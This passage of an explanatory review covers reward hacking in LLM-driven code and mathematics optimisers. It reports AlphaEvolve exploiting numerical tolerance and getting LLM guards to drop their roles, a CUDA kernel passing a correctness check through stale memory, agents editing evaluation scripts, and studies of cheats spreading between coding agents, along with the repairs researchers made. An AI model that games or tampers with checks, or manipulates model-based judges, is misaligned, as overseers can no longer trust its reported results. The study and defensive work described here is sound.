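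Candidates can also adapt to the quirks of whatever scores them. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a program that questions three guards, some of whom lie, to find a $110 prize. Cheap LLMs played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but they earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood them. It then reworded the questions and raised the average to $94. Since the logic needed no improvement, this gain came from suiting the questions to those particular models.

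### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues usually use what they call search mode, in which each candidate program searches for a construction within a time limit and is scored on the best one it finds. Later candidates start from the best construction so far and have to improve it. This favours broad searches early in a run and fine adjustments near the end. The final construction may come from a chain of specialised programs, the last of which may be of little use on its own.

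When the task was to spread N points as far apart as possible on a sphere, the evolved programs often handled certain small values of N case by case and then ran an optimiser. This matters to a user who wants a reusable program, but not to someone who wants only the construction.

In generalizer mode, which the tiling run used, one program has to handle many sizes, and its score combines the results. This worked well on the classic problem of stacking blocks over the edge of a table. The largest possible overhang for n blocks of width 1 is half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 1.14 for five blocks. AlphaEvolve found the correct general form of the solution within one or two iterations. Its program also includes a small adjustment for this particular evaluator, which rejects a stack that balances exactly at the edge. The program subtracts twice the evaluator's numerical tolerance from each position.

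The way the evaluator combines results from different sizes also matters. For a related problem about electric charges on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues averaged the energy over 21 sizes from 4 to 500 points. The best known energy is about 33 for 10 points and 43,863 for 306. Unless the evaluator rescales these energies, a 0.1% saving on the larger arrangement changes the average by more than the smaller one's entire energy, so improvements on small sizes barely affect the score. For a problem about sets of points over finite fields, they avoided this imbalance by averaging normalised set sizes over many large primes.

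Even then, a good average doesn't establish how a construction performs on primes the evaluator never tested. It took a proof to show that one of the constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

Georgiev and colleagues report two ways to get more general programs. The first is to limit which earlier solutions the LLM sees. When they wanted a program that works over a wide range of n, they put earlier solutions into the prompt only for small n, without changing the sizes they scored. This seemed to encourage simpler and more fundamental ideas. The second is to score related problems together, for example by varying both the number of points and the dimension in a geometry problem. In one case, they asked for a single program covering hundreds of versions of a number theory problem. The solutions shared a bell-shaped form, which led the mathematicians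 to a general theorem.

Both recommendations come from experience with many problems, while the paper's controlled comparisons test other things, such as the choice of model. The second recommendation does have a simple rationale, though, because a shortcut that works for one version of a problem adds little to a score averaged over hundreds of versions.

### What changes over a run

A rising score can come from a new algorithm, better constants in an old one, or a closer fit to the test inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues tried to separate these causes in EvoTrace, their dataset of 121 recorded runs containing 10,672 different programs. The runs used four frameworks, OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX (which also changes its search strategy during a run), and five LLMs wrote the edits. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python. The other ten were C++ problems from the AtCoder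 Heuristic Contest, where programmers compete to find good approximate solutions.

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types, and an LLM labelled every edit in the dataset:

| Edit type | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | change the cooling rate of a search |
| Local refinement | add a bonus term to an existing formula |
| Architectural change | replace a brute-force scan with a formula |
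| Composition | add a new kind of move to an existing search |
| Efficiency | replace a full sort with a partial one |
| Bug fix | check whether a helper function has failed |
| Pruning | delete the last phase of an optimisation |
| Refactor | move a definition above its first use |
| External dependency | import a numerical library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement over the parent were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for architectural changes.

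The figure for libraries is the least certain. It rests on 104 edits, and the library label was the only one on which the LLM did poorly when Pelleriti and colleagues compared its labels with a human's. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so an edit that imported a library may have helped because it also changed the algorithm.

Comparing a program's score with its parent's can also mislead. The table's example of a refactor raised the score by 9,248 points without changing the algorithm, presumably because the parent did not compile. Tuning was about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new record for the whole run as among all edits, so it does help, though less often per edit than the rarer types.

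Much of the tuning goes back and forth. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a few iterations later another edit restored the old line. The search then deleted and restored that line again. Restored lines like this one make up the roughly 30% of added lines mentioned earlier. A deleted line typically came back after five iterations, and the share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The main text describes these lines as byte-identical, but according to an appendix, the rate also counts changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. The share of exact copies is therefore probably below 30%.

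Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 programs that had set a new record in their run and, for each, sent the LLM the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, were almost never identical to the original, and scored a median of 76% of the original's score. A record is the best of many attempts, so a new attempt from the same prompt will usually score lower. The result suggests that the prompt, including the programs in it, accounts for much of the gain, and luck for some of the rest.

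In the final experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the gain simple tuning could provide. An LLM picked up to eight numbers in a program from the middle of a run, and a standard optimisation method tried 24 settings of them, using the original evaluator. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared 15 of them, after tuning, with the best program from the entire run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

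The evolutionary search was still needed to produce the programs that the method tuned. But on these mathematical tasks, the second half of a run may often be a slow way to adjust a few constants. The evaluator scores an improvement the same whether it comes from a better constant or a better idea, and constants are easier to change.

### Gains that reverse on private tests

The contest problems have private tests that the optimiser never sees, so Pelleriti and colleagues could check whether gains in the public score carried over to the private tests. For 30 combinations of framework and problem, they compared the starting program with the one that had the best public score. By their count, the private result improved in nine cases, got worse in nine and stayed the same in twelve.

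Some results were far from the averages. On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. On ahc046, OpenEvolve's program lost 1,995 points. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks ended with a worse program than they had started with.

These figures are weak evidence of which framework is safer, since each rests on very few runs. Six of the nine losses were under 70 points, and some were as small as one or three, which could easily be chance. The three large losses are harder to attribute to chance, and in each case a user relying on the public score would have submitted a much worse program than the one the search started with.

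### Accepted programs shape later ones

A program that overfits the scored inputs also affects later candidates, because it enters the archive and parent selection typically favours high scores, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) notes. In the sorting example, once the bitmap sort has the best score, later prompts are likely to include it, and the LLM may keep making it faster without fixing the bug that loses repeated numbers.

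Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, measured how much this inheritance contributes in 1,750 optimisations of prompts and short programs. In half of the design, every proposal edited the best candidate so far, and in the other half it edited the original starting point. The tasks had rules that the starting point lacked, such as which duration formats a program must accept, and the optimiser could learn these only from examples of failures.

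Editing the best candidate raised accuracy on held-out tests by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks. It also beat restarting each time with a summary of every failure, even though the optimiser editing the best candidate saw only four failures per round. Once a candidate had solved some of the cases, new failures replaced them on the list. Yang and Shi acknowledge that their tasks favour methods that accumulate rules, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

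In one task, the optimiser had to learn the names of 12 categories of bank query. Accuracy was 0.372 with inheritance alone, and 0.856 with inheritance plus a sentence telling the LLM to copy facts from the feedback into its instructions. With that sentence but no inheritance, accuracy was 0.317, because each new attempt kept only the four names shown in the first round. Inheritance preserved correct facts in this task, but it would preserve a trick for passing a faulty test in the same way.

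### How accepted cheats spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with teams of coding agents in 17 preregistered experiments. There were 20,111 agents in total, each a single model session that submits work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counts a submission as reward hacking if it breaks these rules to pass the faulty test.

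Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

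Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

The "accepted" label suggests that the cheat is allowed, and the code shows how to do it. Both probably contribute to these rates. The cheat was also the only working example in the record, since no honest program could pass. Most optimisation tasks do have honest solutions, so the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary archive.

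Vaid also connected 256 agents in a network where each saw its six neighbours' work without labels. After one cheater was planted, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. In another experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

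The evidence is mixed on whether cheating carries over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the 70% fell to 39%. In the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. A code optimiser that starts a new LLM request for every edit is closer to the fresh agent, except that its archive puts the old code back into the prompt.

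In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied cheats that one model had learned in training. They used two test programs, one leaky and one strict. The leaky one loads files from the submission, so a submission can interfere with how the tests run or report their results. The strict one calls the submitted function separately and compares the answers. They count a submission as a hack only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the leaky test and fails the strict one.

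They first trained small open models until these used such tricks regularly. They then gave other models some of the resulting code, plans or shared records, and measured how often those models produced confirmed hacks on 163 problems. These are the rates, in per cent, for a source model that mostly altered the test reports:

| Model exposed to the hacks | Ten passing programs as examples | Same, revising after a failure | Shared memory | Plan, with revisions |
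|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

The second column covers only problems on which the first attempt failed, so the figures are best compared within each column. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt, but did so in about a quarter of the cases where that attempt failed and it received the error output. Llama ignored the hacks in code but often followed a plan that contained them. Copying from examples stayed at or near zero when the sources had skipped either stage of the special training.

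The two studies differ on which models are most resistant to cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time and several OpenAI models cheated often, whereas Hu and colleagues found more copying in the Claude models than in GPT-5.5. The studies used different model versions and instructions, so a model's resistance may depend on the setting. Vaid explicitly prohibited the cheat, while Hu and colleagues just asked for a solution.

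Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare hack will spread. Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks, and each new agent sees k of them chosen at random. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ, hacks make up about kxθ of all attempts. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the new fraction of hacks among passing programs is roughly kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the fraction by

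R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an easy task with u = 0.8 gives R ≈ 0.6, so hacks die out. A hard task with u = 0.25 gives R = 2, so hacks double at each step until they are no longer rare. The experiments followed this pattern. On the full set of problems, honest programs tended to dilute the hacks, but on problems that a model could solve at most half the time, hacks often persisted through six generations of agents.

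In one chain of Gemini agents, hacks became more common and the comments defending them became more persuasive. When shown ten examples of code from the sixth generation, Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% when the examples came from the model that started the chain.

Neither study used an evolutionary archive, where parents are usually not drawn uniformly. Suppose 100 programs have passed and the one with the highest score is a hack. A uniform draw would pick it as the parent 1% of the time, compared with about 19% under ShinkaEvolve's ranking rule with α = 1. A hack that outscores every honest program can therefore spread in an archive even when the formula for uniform draws predicts that it will die out.

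## Loopholes in the scoring code

A hack can spread through an archive only if the evaluator gives it a high score. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. This cheating requires no intent, because a search that keeps high-scoring programs will also keep one whose high score comes from a flaw.

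### Numerical tolerance

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find one.

Computers usually store real numbers to about 16 digits, so two mathematically equal distances may differ slightly in the last few digits when computed. The first evaluator therefore treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by putting many of the points in almost the same place, so that slightly different distances counted as equal.

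This works because if two points are δ apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most δ. Suppose the evaluator ignores differences below 10^−9, and a polygon's vertices form two clusters of four, each less than 10^−9 across. The evaluator then treats each vertex as equidistant from the four vertices in the other cluster, and wrongly reports a counterexample to an open problem.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by penalising short sides. The new evaluator scales the polygon so that its two most distant vertices are 1 apart. For each vertex, it finds the four other vertices whose distances d₁, …, d₄ are closest together, takes their mean d, and computes

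E = the largest of d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d over the four distances.

E is 1 if the four distances are equal and larger if they are not. The evaluator divides E by s², where s is the polygon's shortest side. A lower result is better. For the two clusters, E is almost exactly 1, but s is below 10^−9, so the result is above 10^18. A polygon whose shortest side is 0.3 and whose distances are within about 5% of their mean gets roughly 1.05/0.09, or 12.

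With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but mathematicians already knew that such polygons exist. It found none with four, so the question stayed open.

In other problems, Georgiev and colleagues banned the suspicious cases. When they searched for sets of points without convex k-sided polygons, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. For the touching cylinders, they required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, because solutions with nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise benefit from rounding errors. Such a ban needs a cutoff and excludes any genuine solution on the wrong side of it.

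Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. One problem asks how to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, so a computer can check without rounding whether the point (3, 2) lies on the line y = x/3 + 1. Some arrangements cannot be drawn on a whole-number grid, so the search can't find them, but AlphaEvolve still rediscovered one of the main known constructions.

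Another option is interval arithmetic, which stores each number as a lower and an upper limit and widens the range to allow for rounding. If one distance is between 0.4999 and 0.5001 and another is between 0.5002 and 0.5004, the second is certainly larger. The method is well suited to proving that two circles do not overlap. It can't prove by itself that two distances are equal, because the ranges of nearly equal distances overlap too. Erdős's question therefore needs exact numbers or a separate proof.

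### Checks at a finite number of points

Some conditions have to hold everywhere, but an evaluator can check them only at certain points. For example, a function might be positive at every point the evaluator tests but negative somewhere in between.

Georgiev and colleagues noticed a flaw of this type when a candidate scored better than the true optimum. The problem asks for the smallest possible fraction of triples of nodes that form triangles in a large network where a fraction ρ of all pairs of nodes are linked. Mathematicians already know this minimum for every ρ, and it forms a curve. Each candidate had to return 100 networks, which give 100 points on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area earned a better score.

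The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, suppose a network is divided into equal groups, and every node is linked to all the nodes outside its own group and none inside it. With two groups, half of all pairs are linked and there are no triangles. With three, two-thirds of pairs are linked and 22.2% of triples form triangles. Halfway between these two points, at ρ = 7/12, the straight line is at 11.1%, but every large network with that share of pairs linked has triangles in at least 11.9% of its triples. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the area fell below the true minimum.

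The repair relies on an inequality that mathematicians can prove for any ρ ≤ ρ′:

C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

From each point, the new evaluator draws a flat line to the left and a line to the right that rises by 3 for every unit of ρ. It then measures the area below all the lines. At ρ = 7/12, the two-group network gives a limit of 3 × 1/12 = 25% and the three-group network gives 22.2%, so the evaluator uses the smaller one. This is almost twice the true value, and a candidate can lower it only by returning another network that has fewer triangles. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search converged to the correct curve with this score.

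The evaluator for the moving sofa problem had a similar flaw. The problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, given as a sequence of shifts and turns, and the evaluator worked out the largest sofa that could follow it. The evaluator can do this by starting with a shape that fills the corridor and removing every part that leaves the corridor along the path. If it checks only the positions listed in the path, part of the sofa may cut through the corner between positions and still count towards the area.

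The repaired evaluator counts only the area that provably stays inside the corridor at all times. For example, if no point of the sofa travels more than 0.001 between two checks, a point that is more than 0.001 from every wall at the first check can't reach a wall before the second. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path so that each step was very small, and counted only the cells that stayed inside throughout. Standard geometry libraries were too slow and tended to build up errors over thousands of steps.

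With these stricter scores, the search did well:

| Corridor | Best earlier sofa | AlphaEvolve's sofa |
|---|---|---|
| One right-angled corner | area 2.2195, the proven maximum | within 0.02% of that |
| Both a left and a right turn | area 1.6449 | within 1.5% of that |
| Three-dimensional, two turns | volume about 1.77 | volume at least 1.81, probably about 1.84 |

The three-dimensional sofa appears to set a new record, with a proven lower limit of 1.81 compared with the earlier estimate of 1.77.

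A score of this kind is conservative, meaning that f(x) is never greater than u(x). The evaluator that Nagda and colleagues used for splitting networks, described earlier, was also conservative. A conservative score can still rank two candidates wrongly. For example, a sofa with a true volume of 1.84 and a proven volume of 1.80 would rank below one with a true volume of 1.82 and a proven volume of 1.81. But the evaluator can't report a record that doesn't exist. It also doesn't reward large steps, because larger steps need wider safety margins, which reduce the proven volume. Candidates lose some credit under this kind of scoring, about 0.03 for the three-dimensional sofa.

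### A language model inside the evaluator

If the evaluator calls an LLM, a candidate may be able to raise its score by exploiting that model's weaknesses. Georgiev and colleagues tested this with a game in which an evolved program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer. It could pay 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to put a simple question to an "oracle", an LLM that had access to the function and instructions not to reveal it. It could also pay 10 units to consult another LLM without access to the function. The game ended after five wrong answers.

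At first the search worked as intended. The programs sent queries about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then prompted the second LLM to write code to find a function that fitted the answers.

To prevent overfitting, Georgiev and colleagues tested every candidate on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of LLM calls, so they could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. AlphaEvolve eventually found ways of phrasing a question that sometimes led this model to repeat the hidden formula in its answer. After that, the best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest. A program that answered correctly after a single leaked reply earned 990 units, however complicated the function was.

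Georgiev and colleagues closed the loophole by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treating any other reply as "yes", so a reply could no longer contain a formula. But the cheap model often gave wrong answers to harder questions, and the second LLM did not always write good code. The evolved programs beat versions without access to LLMs but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

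In the guard puzzle from the previous section, cheap LLMs play the guards, and choosing one of the three doors at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve's logically perfect questions earned an average of $83, or $94 after rewording. AlphaEvolve then found messages that got the guard models to abandon their assigned roles, and the average rose to the full $110.

Under the puzzle's rules, the final strategy is worse than the one that earned $83. It asks a guard whether the prize is behind a certain door, and the guard who always lies would answer falsely. This is a clear case of the swap in Skalse and colleagues' definition, since f rose from 83 to 110 while u fell.

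Georgiev and colleagues describe no repair for the guard puzzle. Its weakness is that candidates can send the guards any text. Restricting the replies would not help, because the guards already answer yes or no. One solution would be to let candidates build questions only from a fixed set of logical phrases. Ordinary code could then play the guards, which would also prevent errors in interpreting the questions.

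### Measured speed

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an LLM optimiser for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. For each task, the system must write a kernel that computes the same result as a given operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but faster. The evaluator checked whether each kernel's output matched PyTorch's, within a small numerical tolerance, and timed both.

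The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. For a few operations, the reported speedup was 50 times or more. In its announcement, the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

Outside users soon ran their own tests, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Within days, Sakana published a correction, which Halfacree quotes. The company admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had made the evaluation code more robust.

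The quoted statement does not explain the memory exploit, but *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a flaw that may be the same one. A kernel that does nothing can pass the check if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the correct result of an earlier run. It also gets an excellent score because it finishes very quickly. Overwriting that memory before each candidate runs would prevent this.

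Sakana had some warning of the problem, because it had already thrown out some early results in which the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree's original article. Removing the cheats it had noticed did not ensure that the rest of the results were sound.

Seven months after the announcement, the company published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tested a newer version of the optimiser on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. The paper lists just under 90 of these. If both speedups are simple averages, the average on the flawed tasks was about 5 times.

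The paper gives two examples of what it calls "cheating" kernels. In the first, the task is to run a convolution (a standard step in image processing), average the results so that only one number remains at each position, and then apply softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a list with a single number always becomes 1. The task's output was therefore the same constant whatever the input. The winning kernel contains code for the convolution but never uses the result, and returns the constant instead. It was 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

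The second task multiplies an N × M matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its main diagonal. The PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication, which takes about N²M individual multiplications. The winning kernel multiplied each row by one number, which takes only NM multiplications, and ran 51 times as fast. This kernel is correct and useful, but a programmer could get much of the same gain by rewriting the PyTorch version.

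Both kernels return correct results for their tasks, unlike a kernel that does nothing and passes because of old data in memory, so "cheating" has a broader meaning here than in Sakana's correction. In both examples, the speedup is poor evidence of skill at writing kernels.

Lange and colleagues excluded tasks if changing the input barely changed the output, or if an LLM judged the PyTorch version to be inefficient. They also excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros would pass such a task if the evaluator tolerated errors of 0.01.

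They then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and initial settings, measures running time in more than one way, and covers the calculations for both training and running a model. The best kernels for running models were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but the gains for training were smaller.

Even with the stricter checks, the optimiser still measured speed on only one input size during the search. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on other sizes, but kernels for a more complex block of a neural network kept their advantage.

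### Access to the evaluator and the test data

A candidate can cheat without a flaw in the checks if it can change the scoring code or read the answers. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied these two problems separately in *RewardHackingAgents*. In their experiments, an LLM agent tries to improve a machine-learning model by editing files in a folder that contains the training code, the evaluation code and the test data. The three tasks involved credit risk, images and the sentiment of short texts.

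Atinafu and Cohen define tampering as changing the code that calculates or reports the score, and leakage as reading the test data during training. To stop tampering, they calculated the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code kept outside the folder. To stop leakage, they blocked the training code from opening the test files. They then ran scripted attacks that attempted both, in 120 episodes for each combination of defence and model:

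| Defence | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Outside copy of the evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| Test files blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is so clear partly because each defence was designed to stop one of the two attacks. It still shows that a fully protected evaluator can give a high score to a model that has seen the test answers.

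Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents told only to improve the score. These agents tampered with the evaluator in about half the episodes, and the logs recorded no attempts at leakage. When the agents could change the evaluation code, reported scores were often well above the true ones. Scoring with the outside copy eliminated this, though it made the median episode 25% to 31% longer.

The figure of one half is hard to generalise. The models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both very weak by current standards. Any edit that changed the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even if it was careless. The study also pooled two types of agent, so a rate near one half could mean that one type almost always edited the evaluator and the other almost never did. The study may also undercount leakage, because its logs can miss files that an agent opens through a separate program.

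Most code optimisers have some protection against tampering. AlphaEvolve can change only the code between its markers, and ShinkaEvolve checks that the rest of the file is intact. But in the sorting file, `my_sort` runs in the same Python process as `evaluate`, so protecting the evaluator's source code does not protect the copy running in memory.

A safer design runs `my_sort` in a separate process that receives only the unsorted lists, returns only its results, and cannot access the evaluator's files. The timer must also run outside that process, so each measurement includes the time it takes to pass the lists back and forth.

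## High scores that do not carry over to the real task

Even an evaluator with no loopholes can give high scores to programs that don't help the user if it measures the wrong thing. For example, timing a GPU kernel on its own is quick, but the user usually wants a whole training run to go faster.

### A faster kernel in an equally slow training run

Let f be the speedup of a kernel when it runs alone, and h the speedup of a training run that uses it. The original code has a speedup of 1 on both measures. Suppose the optimiser finds a kernel that is twice as fast alone, but the training run takes as long as before. The proxy gap is the gain in f minus the gain in h, or (2 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 1. This equals the whole gain in f, so none of it carried over to the training run.

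A kernel can get an excellent score on *KernelBench* and still be useless for training. The benchmark, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, covers only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's weights, and a kernel can score well without one.

But a perfectly good kernel can produce almost the same gap. If an operation takes up a fraction s of the total time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the total time falls by a fraction

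s × (1 − 1/σ).

This is a form of Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 3% of the run time shortens the run by 1.5%, a speedup of about 1.015. The proxy gap is then 0.985, even though the kernel is twice as fast. If identical runs can differ by 2%, the user may not notice the improvement.

A fairer test compares the measured time saving with the saving the formula predicts. If the operation takes 40% of the run time, doubling its speed should shorten the run by 20%. If the run gets only 5% shorter, the operation's share of the run time can't explain the shortfall.

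Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured the share of running time that LLM-generated kernels could affect in seven workloads. They counted operations like softmax and normalisation, but not large matrix multiplications, which already have highly tuned kernels. The operations they counted took 8.9% to 16.8% of the running time for language models, with the lowest share in the largest model (70 billion parameters), and 58.2% for a recommender system answering queries.

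On 12 recommender tasks, LLM-written kernels beat the existing ones five times, with a median speedup of 1.552×. The expected saving for the recommender is therefore 0.582 × 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552), or about 8.6%. With the same success rate and speedup, the saving for the language models would be only 1.3% to 2.5%. The recommender estimate is rough because a single kernel takes 37.4% of the system's time, so the actual saving depends heavily on whether an LLM can beat that kernel.

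### Kernels inside whole models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five kernel-writing agents on operations from 11 real models and compared the results with the kernels that production software already uses. Average speedups were 1.6 to 6.6 times for the kernels alone, but at most 1.25 times for the whole models.

Correctness was a problem as well as small shares of running time, because only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly inside the models without changes. Some kernels failed when combined. The agents had optimised both entire network layers and the smaller operations inside them, and 37% of the winning layers broke when they used the agent's own versions of those operations. The original scoring had tested each layer with production versions instead. When the agents rewrote the layers to use their own versions, the number of correct layers rose from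 45 to 80.

The isolated scores also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level of the isolated tests, but KDA's end-to-end score was three times as high. That score multiplies speedup by correctness and by the share of models that still work, so KDA's models did not necessarily run three times as fast as Claude Code's.

A speedup also depends on what the evaluator compares the kernel with. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) turned on TF32 in PyTorch, a setting that makes matrix multiplication faster and slightly less precise, and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower overall than PyTorch. A speed score also does not measure memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did.

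A reported speedup can also hide a loss of precision. *CuTeGen* (2026) examined kernels from a rival system, CudaForge, and found lower precision in 24% of the tasks with a reported speedup. The errors may be harmless in a test of one operation but cause problems in a larger program.

### How often gains fail to carry over

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how often this happens. They work at Weco AI, which developed AIDE, and reprint the full study in an appendix to their later benchmark, *SpecBench*.

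The researchers ran a tree-search optimiser for 100 steps on each task, with three models and three attempts per model. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the optimiser was given only the kernel's speedup when run on its own, while the researchers also measured the speed of training runs that used the kernel. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of AtCoder heuristic contests, the optimiser was given its score on a limited set of test cases, and the researchers scored its solutions on the full hidden set.

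Zhao and colleagues call a run reward hacking if the public score improves and the private one does not, or if the kernel fails in the private test. This definition requires neither a loophole nor intent. By this standard, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. These figures seem to include runs with an added self-review step, since the plain optimiser had rates of 78.5% and 44.1%. Its results for each model were:

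| Model | Kernel runs labelled as hacking | Average kernel gap | Contest runs labelled as hacking | Average contest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

The gap is the public improvement minus the private one, each relative to the starting program. On kernels, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of hacking but the largest average gap, so which model is worst depends on the measure. The contest figures are uncertain, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way for Gemini's rate.

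Amdahl's law could explain only some of the kernel results. If a kernel speeds up training by a tiny amount, timing errors can easily make the measured speedup 1 or less, and the run then counts as hacking. But if every kernel helped a little and timing errors were equally likely in both directions, at most about half the runs would get this label, and 78.5% did. Many of the kernels must have slowed training down or failed during it.

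The paper mentions kernels that disable gradients (which the backward pass computes), work only for a few input sizes or change the precision of the whole program. A user would reject most of these, but a score based on forward speed does not penalise them. The rate can also fall without a change to that score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fell from 55% to 32% in a similar kernel test as an agent rewrote its own code.

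### Does a longer search make it worse?

According to the abstract of the workshop study, reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. In the body of the paper, these figures are the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain. For example, if 90% of tasks improved publicly and 32% privately, the difference would be 58 points.

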